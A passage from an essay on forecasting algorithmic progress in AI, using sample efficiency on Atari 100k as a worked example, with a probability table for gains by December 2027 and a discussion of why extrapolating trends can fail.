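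6. Publish the probabilities, and later score them against a forecast of no change.

One example is forecasting how many steps an agent trained from scratch will need a year from now to match EfficientZero's score on Atari 100k. The full history suggests a 50 percent chance of no gain and the recent record at least 67 percent, so 60 percent is a reasonable compromise. If there is a gain, we can assume it is typically half a doubling, similar to EfficientZero V2's, with the spread that Erdil and Sevilla found.

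| Gain by December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Less than 2-fold | 30% |
| 2-fold to 4-fold | 6% |
| More than 4-fold | 4% |

The plain jump model gives a 25 percent chance of a fourfold gain, because it weights the gains before 2022 as heavily as the later ones. The choice between 4 and 25 percent depends mostly on whether one expects the slowdown to last, which the data are not enough to determine. Someone who believes that researchers merely lost interest should choose a number closer to 25 percent.

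In step 4, a forecaster who knows of three promising methods may make the mistake of multiplying their separate gains. Methods often fix the same weakness, so the second one has less to fix. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested whether gains multiply in language models. Several improvements would have cut computation by a factor of 21.7 if they did, but together they cut it by a factor of 7.9.

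### Reasons to trust it, and reasons for doubt

The best argument for extrapolation is that it has worked in other fields. Farmer and Lafond's intervals, once corrected for correlation between years, were reliable across thousands of forecasts for technologies as different as plastics and computer chips. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a forecast deserves more confidence when independent trends agree. Forecasting only one year ahead also helps, because most of the research that will appear by then is already under way.

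On Atari, however, the independent trends differ. Until 2023, progress towards DQN's score roughly followed Dorner's rate, while progress towards EfficientZero's score had nearly stopped. Gundlach and colleagues found that measured progress in language models similarly depends on the starting point. Two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88 percent of the progress they reconstructed, measured in doublings. Both improve efficiency more when models are trained with more compute, so efficiency can seem to improve every year just because compute budgets grow. A trend like that slows when budgets stop growing, even if researchers are as inventive as before.

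*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a related objection to exponential trends. Some savings come from using the hardware more fully, and a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. These savings can look exponential for years, but they are limited. The savings from more replay have a similar limit.

Trends can also speed up without warning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI ability rose faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier line would have predicted too little progress, and could not have calculated from that line when the change would come.

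Another problem with the Atari 100k forecast is that its most important number, the 60 percent chance of no gain, is based on eight years of data, three of which are Christiano's guesses. One more year without a gain would raise the simple estimate from 50 to 55 percent, and a year with a gain would lower it to 45 percent. A single outcome will therefore reveal little about whether the method works. A proper test would require the same kind of forecast for dozens of benchmarks, chosen before anyone knows the results.
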